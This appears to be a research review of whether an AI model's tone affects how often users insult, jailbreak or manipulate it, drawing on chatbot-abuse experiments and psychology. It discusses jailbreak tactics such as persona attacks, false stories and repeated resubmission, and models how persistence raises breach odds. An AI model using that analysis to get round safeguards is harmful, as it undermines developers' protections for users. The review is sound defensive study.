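# Does an assistant's tone change how hard users try to break or manipulate it?

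## What the question asks and what would have to be measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini refuse some requests, and the companies that make them can largely choose how a refusal sounds. Suppose a user wants to read a partner's messages in secret. A warm assistant might reply, "I'm sorry, this sounds like a painful time. I can't help you get into someone else's phone." A formal one might reply, "This service does not provide instructions for accessing another person's device without authorisation." A cold one might reply, "No. I don't help with that." All three withhold the same information, but the user may react to them differently. One user might close the window, while another might swear at the assistant, claim to own the phone, or paste in a prompt from a forum that is meant to switch off the assistant's rules.

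Developers already choose an assistant's tone for other reasons, such as user satisfaction. If tone also changes how often and how hard people attack the assistant, then it is also a security setting, like filters and account bans. This is hard to test because "tone" covers several traits and "attack" covers several behaviours.

### What tone consists of

An assistant's persona is the character and manner of speaking its developer gives it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, distinguish persona training from role-play. In role-play, the model takes on the identity of a particular person or job, such as a therapist. Persona training changes only how the model communicates, and the model still presents itself as an AI assistant. A developer can create a persona by training the model further on rewritten replies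 (fine-tuning) or by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives along with the user's messages. Attackers also assign personas, for instance by telling a model to pretend to be a character without rules, but this is an attack technique, separate from the developer's choice of persona.

Warmth means signs of friendliness, care and good intent in what the assistant says. Ibrahim and colleagues define an assistant's warmth from the user's side, as "the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent". They take the idea from the stereotype content model, a social psychology theory that people judge each other by warmth (whether someone means them well) and competence (whether that person can act on their intentions).

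Coldness is the absence of those signs. A cold reply such as "No. I don't help with that" need not contain an insult, so a study of rude chatbots is weak evidence about chatbots that are only cold. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) measures coldness and unpleasantness separately. Its experiment gave three language models default, cold and sarcastic personas over 90,000 turns of dialogue, and another model graded the replies. Ratings of harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness showed whether the sarcastic persona came across as unpleasant, while ratings of empathic language and humanlikeness showed whether the cold one came across as cold.

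Formality means impersonal, official wording. In *Formality of Language*, the linguists Heylighen and Dewaele (1999) trace it to the avoidance of ambiguity, since a formal writer spells out what a casual speaker leaves to context. They also describe formal style as detached. Detached wording is easy to mistake for coldness, though formal writing can be kind, as in a hospital's letter of condolence. In practice, formal writing does tend to seem colder. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, reports that when people used a live chatbot with a casual or a formal style, the only difference was that the casual one seemed warmer to them.

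Humanlikeness is how much an assistant seems like a person, through a name, emotion, humour or small talk. Researchers usually study it as anthropomorphism, which *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and Egede, 2025) defines as attributing humanlike qualities to non-human things. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) lists a system's designed personality as one trigger of anthropomorphism.

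Warmth and humanlikeness overlap, but researchers can measure them separately. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) scores how humanlike a text's tone is by comparing the probability a language model assigns to "he said" or "she said" for that text with the probability it assigns to "it said". Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with a different metric from the same paper, which scores whether a text reads more like the words of a friend or mentor or those of a stranger or examiner. The evidence on how closely the two traits are related is mixed. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested a Gemini 2.0 chatbot at three levels of warmth and three of competence. More warmth made the chatbot seem more human, while more competence had no clear effect. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) cites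 earlier work suggesting the opposite, that clarity and precision matter more than warmth.

Most experiments change several of these traits at once. Ibrahim and colleagues' "warm" training replies were also more informal. The friendly version of Derner and colleagues' navigation chatbot was warmer than the direct version, but it was also politer, encouraged users, repeated instructions when they were confused and added remarks about landmarks. Warmth is also hard to separate from personalisation because users who find a chatbot personalised tend to find it warm too, as *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out. If the friendly version of a chatbot drew fewer insults, any of these differences could be the cause. Identifying which one matters little to a developer who plans to adopt all the traits together, but it matters a lot to a bank that wants to sound kind without sounding casual.

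### Three things users do

Affective hostility consists of insults, threats and swearing aimed at the assistant. A user attempts a jailbreak when they deliberately try to get the assistant to do what its rules forbid, whether or not they succeed. The glossary of AI attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user, intended to get around restrictions on what the model may output.

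Users also try to win concessions through persuasion or deception. A customer might tell a shop's chatbot that a parcel never arrived, plead for a discount, or keep arguing after a refusal. The assistant may have the authority to grant the refund if the story is true, so the customer is trying to sway its judgement rather than make it break its rules. This overlaps with jailbreaking when, for example, someone poses as a doctor to get information that the assistant withholds from everyone.

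Researchers categorize these behaviors differently. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) search chat logs for eight kinds of wording, which they sort into three families. The "affective" family covers insults, threats, profanity and identity-based hate; the "coercive" family covers jailbreak prompts, aggressive demands and false claims of authority; and the "content" family covers pressure for sexual material. They also warn that an automatic content filter detects toxicity but not its target, so it misses a polite jailbreak but flags a request for a racist joke.

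Surveys have a different problem, because many people jailbreak without knowing the word. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) define jailbreaking broadly, as an attempt to overcome a system's built-in limitations. They asked British users whether a chatbot had ever refused them a task and, if so, whether they had then tried to get the answer anyway. This wording includes people who rephrase a harmless question after a mistaken refusal, but excludes attackers who were never refused because their first trick worked.

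A finding about one of the three behaviours may not hold for the others, because people have different reasons for each. Insulting an assistant usually gains the user nothing except relief. A jailbreaker wants something and may stay polite, since politeness has no downside and might help. A person who lies to a refund bot may feel no anger towards it. A tone that soothes annoyed users could therefore have no effect on determined attackers, or even encourage them.

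### The quantity that matters for security

What a developer wants to keep down, on the security side, is the number of breaches: cases in which an attacker gets what the rules were supposed to prevent. A simple formula connects breaches to the things that tone might change:

**Expected breaches = U × a × [1 − (1 − s)^n]**

Here U is the number of users, and a is the attempt rate, the share of users who make at least one jailbreak or manipulation attempt. The success per attempt, s, is the chance that a single attempt works. The number of attempts per attacker, n, stands in for attack effort, which could also be measured in time or money. One attempt fails with probability 1 − s, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − s)^n, so the bracket, 1 − (1 − s)^n, is the chance that at least one succeeds. The formula counts an attacker who succeeds five times only once, and it leaves out insults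 and how much damage each breach does.

Tone could in principle affect every term. A likeable persona may attract more users (U) or different ones (a). The wording of a refusal may affect whether an ordinary user becomes an attacker (a) and whether an attacker gives up or tries again (n). Developers set tone by retraining or instructing the model, which may also make the model easier or harder to sway (s).

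Halving a always halves the expected breaches, but halving s or n does roughly the same only while n × s is small. Once attackers try so often that nearly all of them get through, the bracket is close to 1, and a persona that made them somewhat less persistent would barely reduce breaches. A developer who fills in the numbers can use the formula to weigh a fall in attempts against a rise in s.

The exponent assumes that tries are independent and all have the same chance of success, which isn't true of real attacks. People learn from refusals, so later tries may work better than early ones, in which case the formula gives too low a figure. But requests also differ in difficulty. If half of them succeed easily and the other half never do, extra tries help far less than the formula predicts from the average s, so its figure is too high. Attackers also copy from each other, so one person's discovery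 can raise s for everybody.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a related but more detailed formula for catastrophic misuse. They multiply the expected number of attempts by the damage per success and by the chance of success, averaged over how much time attackers are willing to spend. Their "attempts" are much larger, each involving more than two weeks of a novice's effort to cause large-scale harm. They too assume that attempts are independent, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though a developer can set them cautiously. Their model also fixes the number of attempts per year and lets the assistant affect risk only through the time an attack takes, so it would not capture any effect of a persona on how many people attack.

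Even s, which looks like the easiest term to measure, depends on how one counts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested an attack that repeatedly sent unchanged requests to a model. The attack appeared to succeed 100% of the time under a check that only looked for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when another model, Qwen3, judged the content of the answers. A single refusal did not rule out a harmful answer on a later try. An s from one study may therefore not be compatible with an n from another.

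### Selection and elicitation

Suppose that users swear at a flirtatious companion app ten times as often as at a tax helpline. The companion's manner may provoke them, which would be elicitation, a difference in hostility that arises from what the assistant says. Or the app may attract people who would swear at any chatbot, which would be selection, a difference that arises because different assistants attract different users. If the whole gap is selection, giving the companion the helpline's manner will not make its current users swear less.

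Zeng and colleagues use timing to separate selection from elicitation. They count hostility in a user's opening message as selection, because the assistant hasn't said anything yet, and hostility after a reply as elicitation. They call this split a coarse proxy, and it can misclassify hostility in both directions. A person who arrives in a bad mood may hold back for one message and swear in the next, whatever the reply. A regular user may open with an insult provoked by yesterday's conversation. Their logs, from a 2023 site for comparing models, also don't show which users picked their model and which got one anonymously.

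Random assignment solves this problem. If chance decides which tone each user gets, users who would be hostile to any assistant end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the tone. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes such an experiment on a live platform, Agnes AI. In December 2025, the platform randomly assigned 4,865 users to a warm "relational" persona and 4,721 to a concise, neutral one, and kept each user on the same persona for eighteen days. The personas differed along five dimensions, including how the chatbot dealt with conflict, so the design can isolate the effect of the whole persona but not of warmth alone.

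Randomisation also has limits. If irritable users quit the neutral version but stay with the warm one, comparing only the users who remain on the last day reintroduces selection bias, so the analyst has to include everyone who was assigned a persona. An experiment on existing users cannot show which new users an assistant known for its warmth would attract. Developers should care about that too, because some of those new users may come to attack the assistant.

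### The kinds of evidence

Each kind of research on the question reaches only part of the formula.

| Kind of evidence | What it typically records | Term it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological theory | Reasons to expect more or less aggression and resistance | Direction of change in a and n, not the size |
| Laboratory experiments | Insults or cheating under a tone that the experimenter assigns | a, by analogy |
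| Randomised tests on real users | What users do after replies assigned by chance | a and n |
| Conversation logs | Insults and jailbreak prompts in everyday traffic | a, with selection and elicitation mixed |
| Surveys and interviews | Attempts and motives that people report | a, and the reasons behind n |
| Red-team exercises and prize games | Tries, time and success of invited attackers | n and s |
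| Tests of the models themselves | How often a model gives way under different personas | s |

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose, with permission, to find its weaknesses. It cannot measure a, because everyone who takes part has already agreed to attack. Laboratory experiments can control tone, but a volunteer who insults a chatbot in a twenty-minute session is very different from someone who spends a weekend trying to break one. The most direct test would randomly assign a tone to real users of a working assistant, hold the rules constant, and count every jailbreak attempt, including the ones that fail.

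## Why psychology predicts both more and less abuse of a friendly assistant

Psychologists have several theories about when people mistreat each other, and a developer could apply most of them to an assistant's tone. Some imply that warmth reduces abuse, while others imply that it encourages it. Applying any of them to an assistant assumes that users respond to a computer's manners at all.

### Social rules, reciprocity and guilt

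The main support for that assumption is the "computers are social actors" account, which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1990s. In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used a different one. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass suggest that the human brain has not evolved quickly enough to treat modern media differently from real people. On this view, politeness to a computer is a habit. A social cue, such as talking, triggers manners that users learned with people, even though they know they are dealing with a machine. Users should therefore show a warm assistant some of the courtesy they show a warm stranger, and show a cold assistant less.

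Reciprocity gives a more specific reason to behave well. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner described it in 1960 as a norm that people should help those who have helped them. In *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* (2019), Jeong, Minson and colleagues extend it to tone, arguing that if people take friendliness as a kindness, they should repay it with friendliness. Nass and his colleague Youngme Moon found a similar effect with computers. They asked people to help a computer match its colour palette to human perception, and people spent much longer on the task if that computer had earlier given them useful search results (*Following Our Programming*, a blog post on The Dish, 2013).

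But people helped that computer because it had been useful to them, and nothing in the experiment required it to be nice. Users have the same reason to feel goodwill toward a cold assistant that fixes their spreadsheet. When a warm assistant refuses a request, the user doesn't get the help they came for, so they have only its tone to reciprocate.

Guilt could restrain people who stand to gain from behaving badly. Someone tempted to cheat expects to feel worse afterwards if the victim was kind, and so decides against it. This mechanism looks weak with machines. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) titled a paper *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*, and de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, found that people gave more money to a human than to a computer. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology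 of Humans and Machines*, conclude that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. Politeness takes almost no effort, whereas a user who is honest with a refund bot can lose the refund. The social-rules account therefore explains why users might not swear at a warm assistant more convincingly than it explains why they might not cheat it.

### Whether anyone seems to be there

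Dehumanisation means denying that someone has the mental life of a full human being. It leaves a person with less reason to feel sympathy or shame, so mistreating the target becomes easier. Most users never saw an AI assistant as human, but they differ in how much mind they sense in it. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, divide perceived mind into agency, such as the ability to plan and act, and experience, such as the ability to feel.

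Warmth should mainly affect how capable of feeling an assistant seems. An assistant that expresses concern or regret gives the impression of having feelings, and even a faint impression should make users hesitate to insult it. A cold assistant may seem highly capable of planning but give no sign that an insult could hurt it.

*Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018) found that people who attributed less mind to a virtual robot responded to it more aggressively, which fits part of this account. How humanlike the robot was did not by itself predict abuse, which suggests that a human name and some small talk won't protect an assistant unless they also lead users to attribute more mind to it. Insulting a robot might also lead people to attribute less mind to it, because they then have a motive to decide that it can't be hurt.

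In *Human Aggression* (2002), Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman count an act as aggressive only if the perpetrator believes that it will harm the target and that the target wants to avoid it. By that definition, someone who swears at an assistant they regard as an object is venting rather than being aggressive. Someone who wants to hurt needs a target that seems able to suffer, so they would find a persona that sounds wounded more attractive to abuse than one that sounds like a machine. Dehumanisation predicts the opposite for everyone else.

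### Expectations and frustration

In 1939 the psychologist John Dollard and his colleagues proposed that frustration leads to aggression. In *Frustration-aggression hypothesis* (1989), Leonard Berkowitz limited their core claim to the hostile, emotional aggression that arises when something interferes with a goal the person expected to reach. Grimm (2008), in *Frustration Aggression Theory*, likewise cites work in which a blocked goal led to aggression only when the block was unexpected, and adds that how close the person was to the goal also seems to matter.

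A humanlike manner can make users more surprised when an assistant fails. Someone who types an order number into a plain menu expects little of it. If an assistant called Sophie jokes with the same customer and asks about their day, they may assume that it also understands their problem, and its third irrelevant answer will be more galling than an error message. Warmth can also raise expectations without any humanlike details. After reading "I'd be happy to help with whatever you need", a user will be more disappointed by a refusal two messages later than if the assistant had been cold from the start.

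The same theory suggests that warmth can also protect against abuse. Berkowitz's revised model treats unpleasant feeling as the main cause of anger. The Penn State textbook chapter *Anger* reports that people become less angry when positive emotions accompany a frustration, so a kind apology might ease the disappointment that a kind greeting helped create. The theory doesn't predict which effect is larger. If the theory is right, though, warmth helps when the assistant is reporting a failure and does harm when it comes earlier, in promises the assistant can't keep.

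Berkowitz also noted that frustration can provoke people even when it is neither arbitrary nor aimed at them personally. Explaining a refusal may therefore reduce a user's anger without removing it.

### Kindness as a sign of an easy target

A user who hasn't lost their temper might study the assistant's tone for clues about what they can get away with.

*Bliss is ignorance* (Barasch, Levine and Schweitzer, 2016) suggests why extreme cheerfulness might invite exploitation. People infer how someone views the world from the emotion that person shows. Moderate cheerfulness tells them little, because politeness so often requires it. They tend to explain extreme cheerfulness by assuming that the person avoids bad news and doesn't think hard about it. This makes the person seem naive, and therefore unlikely to question a lie. Across six studies, people judged very happy individuals to be more naive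 than moderately happy ones. Advisers with a conflict of interest were more likely to give very happy people biased advice, and participants were more likely to pick them as negotiation opponents when the chance to exploit them was obvious.

The researchers use "naivety" to mean a lack of worldly experience, not low intelligence. An assistant could know a great deal of chemistry and still sound as if it would believe any story about why someone needs a recipe. Their finding applies more to gushing assistants than to kind ones. A persona that greets every message with delight might attract made-up stories, while a calm, considerate one might not.

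Friendliness may also suggest that there is room to bargain. People with more power tend to use less polite language, so a listener may take politeness as a sign of weakness or dependence. To test how tone affects haggling, Jeong and colleagues messaged 775 people selling used iPhones on Craigslist, an American classified-ads site, always offering 80% of the asking price. Sellers were about equally willing to lower their price whether the message was "warm and friendly" or "tough and firm". But those who lowered it gave tough buyers 75% of the requested discount on average, and warm buyers 66%.

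In a laboratory version, 70 pairs bargained over an antique sugar bowl, and every buyer opened with an offer of $250. Sellers' first replies were friendlier to warm buyers than to tough ones, but they asked the warm buyers for more, $471 compared with $414, and the warm buyers ended up paying about 15% more. If users treat assistants the same way, a warm persona could receive fewer insults but more manipulation, and a developer who counted only insults would wrongly conclude that it was safer.

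Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the negotiation paper, was later accused of data fraud in other work. Her three co-authors state on the paper's Many Co-Authors page that she was not involved in collecting data for any of its studies.

A price is also easier to negotiate than a safety rule. Tone matters in haggling because neither side knows how far the other will go. A shop's refund bot is in a similar position because the customer may reasonably suspect it has some discretion. An assistant that never gives instructions for making a nerve agent has nothing to negotiate, but a gentle refusal could make the user think it does. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) cites a study of how people turn down requests from friends, in which softening words such as "could" and "may" made a refusal seem more polite but did not necessarily stop the friend from asking again.

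Classical economics predicts that tone has no effect. When two parties' interests conflict, a friendly or stern manner is "cheap talk", which carries no information because anyone can adopt it freely, so a sensible opponent ignores it. The Craigslist sellers did not ignore it. An experienced jailbreaker might, knowing that a company chose the assistant's voice and that the voice is a poor guide to how well the assistant's rules hold up.

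### Commands and the urge to resist

The best-developed case against a stern assistant comes from reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966. Reactance is the urge to win back a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away. Steindl, Jonas and colleagues (2015) describe how it develops in *Understanding Psychological Reactance*. When a message threatens a freedom people believe they have, they feel an unpleasant arousal, which grows with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat. To relieve it, they may do the forbidden thing, watch others do it, belittle whoever made the threat, or lash out. The forbidden option also becomes more attractive.

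Wording affects how large the threat seems. "Must", "should" and "ought" provoke more reactance than "could" and "consider". Cox and colleagues showed this with a chatbot that gave lifestyle advice to 158 people. A blunt version, which told them what they should not eat or buy, provoked more reactance than a polite version, but participants found the polite version dull.

These findings concern commanding language, not coldness. "No. I don't help with that" is cold, but it describes what the assistant does without giving the user orders. "You must not ask for this, and you should reconsider your behaviour" is much more controlling, and "Please, you really must look after yourself" is just as controlling, though warmer. Formal refusals can likewise either state what the service provides or tell users what they may do. Reactance theory therefore predicts that cold and formal personas will provoke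 resistance only insofar as they give orders or lecture.

Every refusal also restricts the user to some degree, whatever its tone. When Dade County in Florida banned detergents containing phosphates in 1972, residents smuggled them in from neighbouring counties or stocked up in bulk. *Counterfinality* recounts that people in Miami then rated phosphate detergents as more effective than people in Tampa did, which had no ban. Smuggling takes planning, so it is closer to jailbreaking than an angry outburst is. The residents were reacting to the ban itself, and a politely worded one might have had the same effect.

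Giving reasons may help a little. In work that Steindl and colleagues review, people imagined that someone had stopped them from viewing a flat they might have rented. Their heart rates rose at once if the restriction seemed illegitimate, and still rose, but later, if they heard a good reason for it.

### Deterrence and challenge

Many people would expect a stern assistant to deter attackers, because a firm manner signals dominance and an attacker who expects to fail may not try. Others would expect attackers to take sternness as a challenge. Cox and colleagues mention a study in which rude exercise robots made people feel more competitive and work out harder than polite ones did.

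A theory of effort that Brehm and others developed in the 1980s suggests when each view would hold. People put more effort into a task as it gets harder, until success seems impossible, and then they stop. Steindl and colleagues apply this theory to lost freedoms, though they consider it an open question what happens once a freedom can't be recovered. A refusal that makes the rules seem difficult but possible to get around would raise n, the number of attempts per attacker in the formula for expected breaches, while one that makes them seem unbreakable would lower it.

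Research on restrictions supports the same conclusion. People tend to talk themselves into accepting a restriction that is certain to take effect, but react against one that might still fall through. By that logic, users' reactions depend mainly on whether a refusal sounds final. A warm assistant can sound as final as a cold one, for example by saying "I'm sorry, I know this is hard. I won't help with it, however the request is worded." But no tone can convince attackers that a rule is unbreakable if they have just read about a working jailbreak on a forum.

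### Which behaviours the theories explain

These theories explain insults and cheating better than they explain a planned jailbreak. Berkowitz's account covers only emotional aggression, and dehumanisation removes a restraint on cruelty without supplying a reason to attack. A planned jailbreak doesn't meet Anderson and Bushman's definition of aggression if the attacker wants the answer and has no wish to hurt the assistant. Reactance and the theory of effort are more relevant because they deal with people who want something forbidden, but they too start with a person who has already met a restriction, so they explain little about someone who opens a new account with a tested prompt ready to paste in.

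| Theory | Predicted direction | Behaviour covered |
|---|---|---|
| Social rules and reciprocity | Less abuse of a warm assistant | Insults; cheating to a lesser degree |
| Anticipated guilt | Less abuse of a warm assistant, but weak with machines | Cheating |
| Dehumanisation | More abuse of a cold assistant that seems mindless | Insults |
| Frustration and aggression | More abuse of a humanlike or over-promising assistant when it fails; less if it is kind about the failure | Insults |
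| Perceived naivety | More exploitation of a very cheerful assistant | Cheating; jailbreaks that rely on a false story |
| Friendliness as a sign of weakness | More pressure on a warm assistant | Haggling and repeated requests |
| Cheap talk | No effect of tone | Cheating and jailbreaks |
| Reactance | More resistance to a commanding assistant | Insults; jailbreaks after a refusal |
| Effort and difficulty | More attempts against a stern assistant until success seems impossible, then fewer | Repeated jailbreak attempts |

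## Experiments on insults and aggression

Several of these theories predict how users will react when an assistant gets something wrong and they lose patience. Researchers can study this by building a chatbot that makes mistakes on purpose, randomly giving users versions that differ in manner, and looking at what the users type back. Only a few teams have done this, with chatbots or virtual robots that predate today's language models. They counted insults, swearing and sarcasm, but not jailbreak attempts.

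### A polite, an apologetic and a rude chatbot

A German experiment comes closest to testing tone alone. In *You are an Idiot!*, Brendel, Greve and colleagues (2020) asked 169 people to book a tyre change through a car dealership's chatbot. For all of them, the chatbot had a man's name, "Gerd Müller", and a stock photo of a customer service employee. It first offered an appointment at 11 p.m. on a Sunday more than a year away. When the user turned that down, it asked them to suggest a date, rejected their suggestion, and only then offered a sensible appointment.

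The three versions differed only in wording. The researchers modelled them on the "drama triangle", a 1968 account of abusive relationships in which people play the helper, the victim or the persecutor. The helper said "please" and "thank you" and used cheerful words such as "great". The victim kept apologising and criticised itself ("Sadly, I still make many mistakes"). The persecutor left out the courtesies, gave orders and blamed the user for the failed booking.

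| Version | Users | Share who used abusive language | Average frustration (1–8) | Average satisfaction (1–8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper (polite) | 54 | 0% | 3.81 | 4.52 |
| Victim (apologetic) | 59 | 17% | 3.72 | 4.83 |
| Persecutor (rude, blaming) | 56 | 38% | 4.15 | 3.17 |

The gap between the polite and rude versions is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the apologetic and rude versions is less certain. Their percentages correspond to about 10 and 21 people, and a standard test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, whereas the paper reports one below 0.001.

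Frustration hardly differed between the three groups, which is some evidence against the idea that a rude chatbot gets more abuse because it makes people more frustrated. Perhaps participants felt it was acceptable to be rude back. But they rated their frustration after the chatbot had finally booked a suitable appointment, so any anger they felt earlier may have passed.

Users were at least as satisfied with the apologetic version as with the polite one, but about one in six abused it. This is a reason not to equate warmth with humility. Brendel and colleagues advise designers to show that the assistant wants to help without seeming to take the mistake personally.

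The share of users who swore at the chatbot was probably lower than 38%. One author decided which messages were abusive, and counted sarcasm, irony and words typed in capitals as well as insults. Sarcasm was a likely response to a chatbot that told people they were "unable to accept" an appointment at eleven on a Sunday night. Participants also didn't need the appointment, which is another reason to treat the figure with care. The 0% is uncertain too, since a sample of 54 could contain no abusive users even if the true rate were 5%.

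More importantly for a developer, the rude chatbot scolded people for its own mistakes, which is much worse than being cold. The experiment is therefore good evidence against an assistant that does this, but much weaker evidence against one that is merely curt.

### A humanlike chatbot and a plain one

In *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (2023), Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues varied humanlikeness instead. According to *Stupid computer!* (2024), a press release from Brendel's university, TU Dresden, the humanlike chatbot had a name, a gender and a picture, and gave very friendly answers with emojis. The plain chatbot had none of these features, so warmth and humanlikeness changed together.

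In the first of two online experiments, 175 people each used one of the two chatbots, both of which worked without errors. The researchers saw no increase in frustration or aggression. In the second, 201 people used chatbots that made a series of errors. Some users became frustrated, and frustration drove aggression, especially among impulsive people. The researchers measured aggression by the language users directed at the chatbot, such as swearing and insults, and distinguished highly offensive words from milder ones. They estimated that about 10% of users behave aggressively towards chatbots.

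The chatbot's errors set off the aggression, and neither manner provoked it while the chatbot worked. This conclusion comes from comparing two separate experiments, and nobody randomly assigned people to a working or a faulty chatbot. Still, it suggests that developers who want fewer insults should fix the assistant's mistakes before adjusting its personality.

Once errors occurred, how human the chatbot seemed made a difference in three ways:

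- It increased frustration directly. People who saw the chatbot as more human were more frustrated by its errors, which fits the theory that humanlike details raise expectations.
- It reduced frustration indirectly. The same people were more satisfied with the service, and satisfied people were less frustrated.
- It made the aggression milder. Frustrated users were less likely to use highly offensive words with a more humanlike chatbot.

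Making a chatbot more humanlike may do little to reduce the number of users who attack it, because it raises frustration in some ways and lowers it in others. The researchers had expected a humanlike chatbot to face less aggression, but according to TU Dresden, the results contradicted this. The clearest benefit was that the worst language became rarer, which matters to a company whose staff have to read the transcripts.

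I would not lean hard on the three pathways.

The researchers assigned the chatbot's design, but the pathways depend on how human each user thought it was, and someone who has just lost their temper with a chatbot may rate it as less human afterwards. The finding about offensive words also rests on only about 20 people, if 10% of the 201 were aggressive. *F*** You!*, an earlier conference paper by Riquel, Brendel and colleagues (2021), reports the same pattern, including that impulsive users tend to insult a faulty chatbot severely, but it describes the same 201-person experiment and so adds no independent confirmation.

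### Power and perceived mind

Dehumanisation theory attributes abuse to seeing the target as less than fully human, rather than to the target's errors. *Mindless Robots get Bullied* tested the theory by varying how humanlike a virtual robot was and by giving some participants a "power prime", a short task meant to make them feel powerful. Feeling powerful tends to make people see other humans as less than fully human. If the same were true of robots, abuse should have been worst when participants who felt powerful faced the machinelike robot.

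That robot received significantly less abuse, so a machinelike persona will not necessarily attract more of it. The power prime also did not make people attribute less mind to the robot. People who feel powerful may find robots less threatening and so have less reason to belittle them, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

The link between perceiving less mind in the robot and abusing it more held up better. It appeared in every condition except the machinelike robot with no power prime, which is the condition that most resembles an ordinary user typing to a plain assistant. The link is also a correlation, because the researchers measured how much mind people saw in the robot but did not manage to change it.

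### Gendered personas

A persona often comes with a gender, and much of the worst reported abuse is sexual. The New Statesman (2021) describes a team that built a bot for an Amazon Alexa challenge. Some users became abusive out of frustration when the bot malfunctioned, but the team also saw severe gender-based abuse of its female persona. Some people opened with abuse, and others switched to it suddenly in the middle of a normal conversation. Abuse in the first message can't be a reaction to the bot's tone, though it may be a reaction to its name or voice. The team observed only one bot, so its experience does not show how users would have treated a male version.

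Comparisons of male and female personas have produced mixed results. Siegel's *The Ethical Implications of the Chatbot User Experience* reports Sheryl Brahnam's finding that users directed more sexual and profane comments at female-presenting chatbots than at male-presenting ones. Bagchi (2023) had 64 people reward and punish a robot as it performed two tasks. How much they punished it varied significantly with the task but not with the robot's gendered appearance.

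These results don't necessarily conflict. Bagchi's participants were told to punish the robot when appropriate, whereas Brahnam's users chose to make sexual remarks. A sample of 64 could also miss a small or moderate difference. The safest reading is that a female persona may attract more sexual abuse, but there is no good evidence that it attracts more aggression of every kind.

Gender complicates research on tone because, as Siegel notes, people associate women with kindness and warmth. A developer who makes an assistant warmer and also gives it a woman's name changes two things that could affect abuse, perhaps in opposite directions. The chatbot in the tyre-change experiment was male in all three versions, which makes the comparison between them fair. However, participants might still have directed some abuse at a polite version with a woman's name.

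### Friendly and direct language models

Experiments with current language models vary tone more realistically, but they have mostly measured whether users liked the chatbot. Derner and colleagues gave 312 people a friendly or a direct version of a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which guided them to an embassy on a map. The friendly version scored about six points higher on a satisfaction scale from 19 to 133, and 76% of its users found the embassy, versus 62% with the direct version. The researchers did not measure hostility.

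Other studies leave the same gap. *The Artificial Personality Model* reports three experiments, with 395 people in total, in which an assistant's personality affected satisfaction, the intention to keep using it and the sense of dealing with a social being. *Rethinking Conversation Styles of Chatbots from the Customer Perspective* has a more suitable design for this question. It compared warm and cold chatbots that were either competent or incompetent, which could show whether warmth helps more when the chatbot is failing. However, its 320 participants answered questions about accepting the chatbot and the risk of shopping with it.

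*Polite But Boring?*, the study of lifestyle advice that found more reactance to blunt wording, also compared the emotions each tone provoked. According to *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), its polite chatbot made people least angry, and direct wording drew negative reactions. This is some evidence for politeness, but anger doesn't necessarily lead to insults. In the tyre-change experiment, groups with similar levels of frustration became abusive at very different rates.

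### Whether users copy an assistant's style

An assistant's tone could also affect how hostile users are without making them angry. People in conversation tend to adopt each other's way of speaking, which linguists call accommodation. If users do this with assistants, they would write more courteously to a courteous assistant and more curtly, perhaps even rudely, to a curt one.

Earlier research gives this idea some support. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) cites work in which users adapted their style to the agent's, but notes that researchers have paid little attention to users' politeness in particular.

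Derner and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because they randomly assigned each person a chatbot style. The friendly chatbot wrote longer messages and used more positive words, but its users did neither. The researchers also measured overall writing style and found no sign that users had shifted towards their chatbot's style. The conversations were short and the task was narrow, so users had little opportunity to change how they wrote.

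The same researchers did find that some kinds of words, including pronouns, numbers and emotional words, rose and fell together in the chatbot's and the user's messages. Of 37 word categories, 13 correlated reliably in conversations with the direct chatbot and 7 in those with the friendly one. This is not evidence that users pick up warmth more readily than other tones. It also doesn't show whether users were matching the chatbot or the reverse, since the chatbot's replies also depended on the user's messages.

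The chatbot may well have done most of the copying. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) analysed real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that the model moved towards its users' style far more than people normally do with each other. Users moved towards ChatGPT's style about as much as they would towards another person's. In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) compared 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT with 10,784 between people, and found that convergence with ChatGPT declined as a conversation went on.

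Mitiaeva and Xiao also looked at softened wording, such as hedges. Softening was associated with more accommodation between humans, but with less when ChatGPT did it. These are correlations in logs, so they don't show that gentle wording backfires. ChatGPT may soften its language most when it is declining a request or correcting the user, which is when the two sides would diverge anyway.

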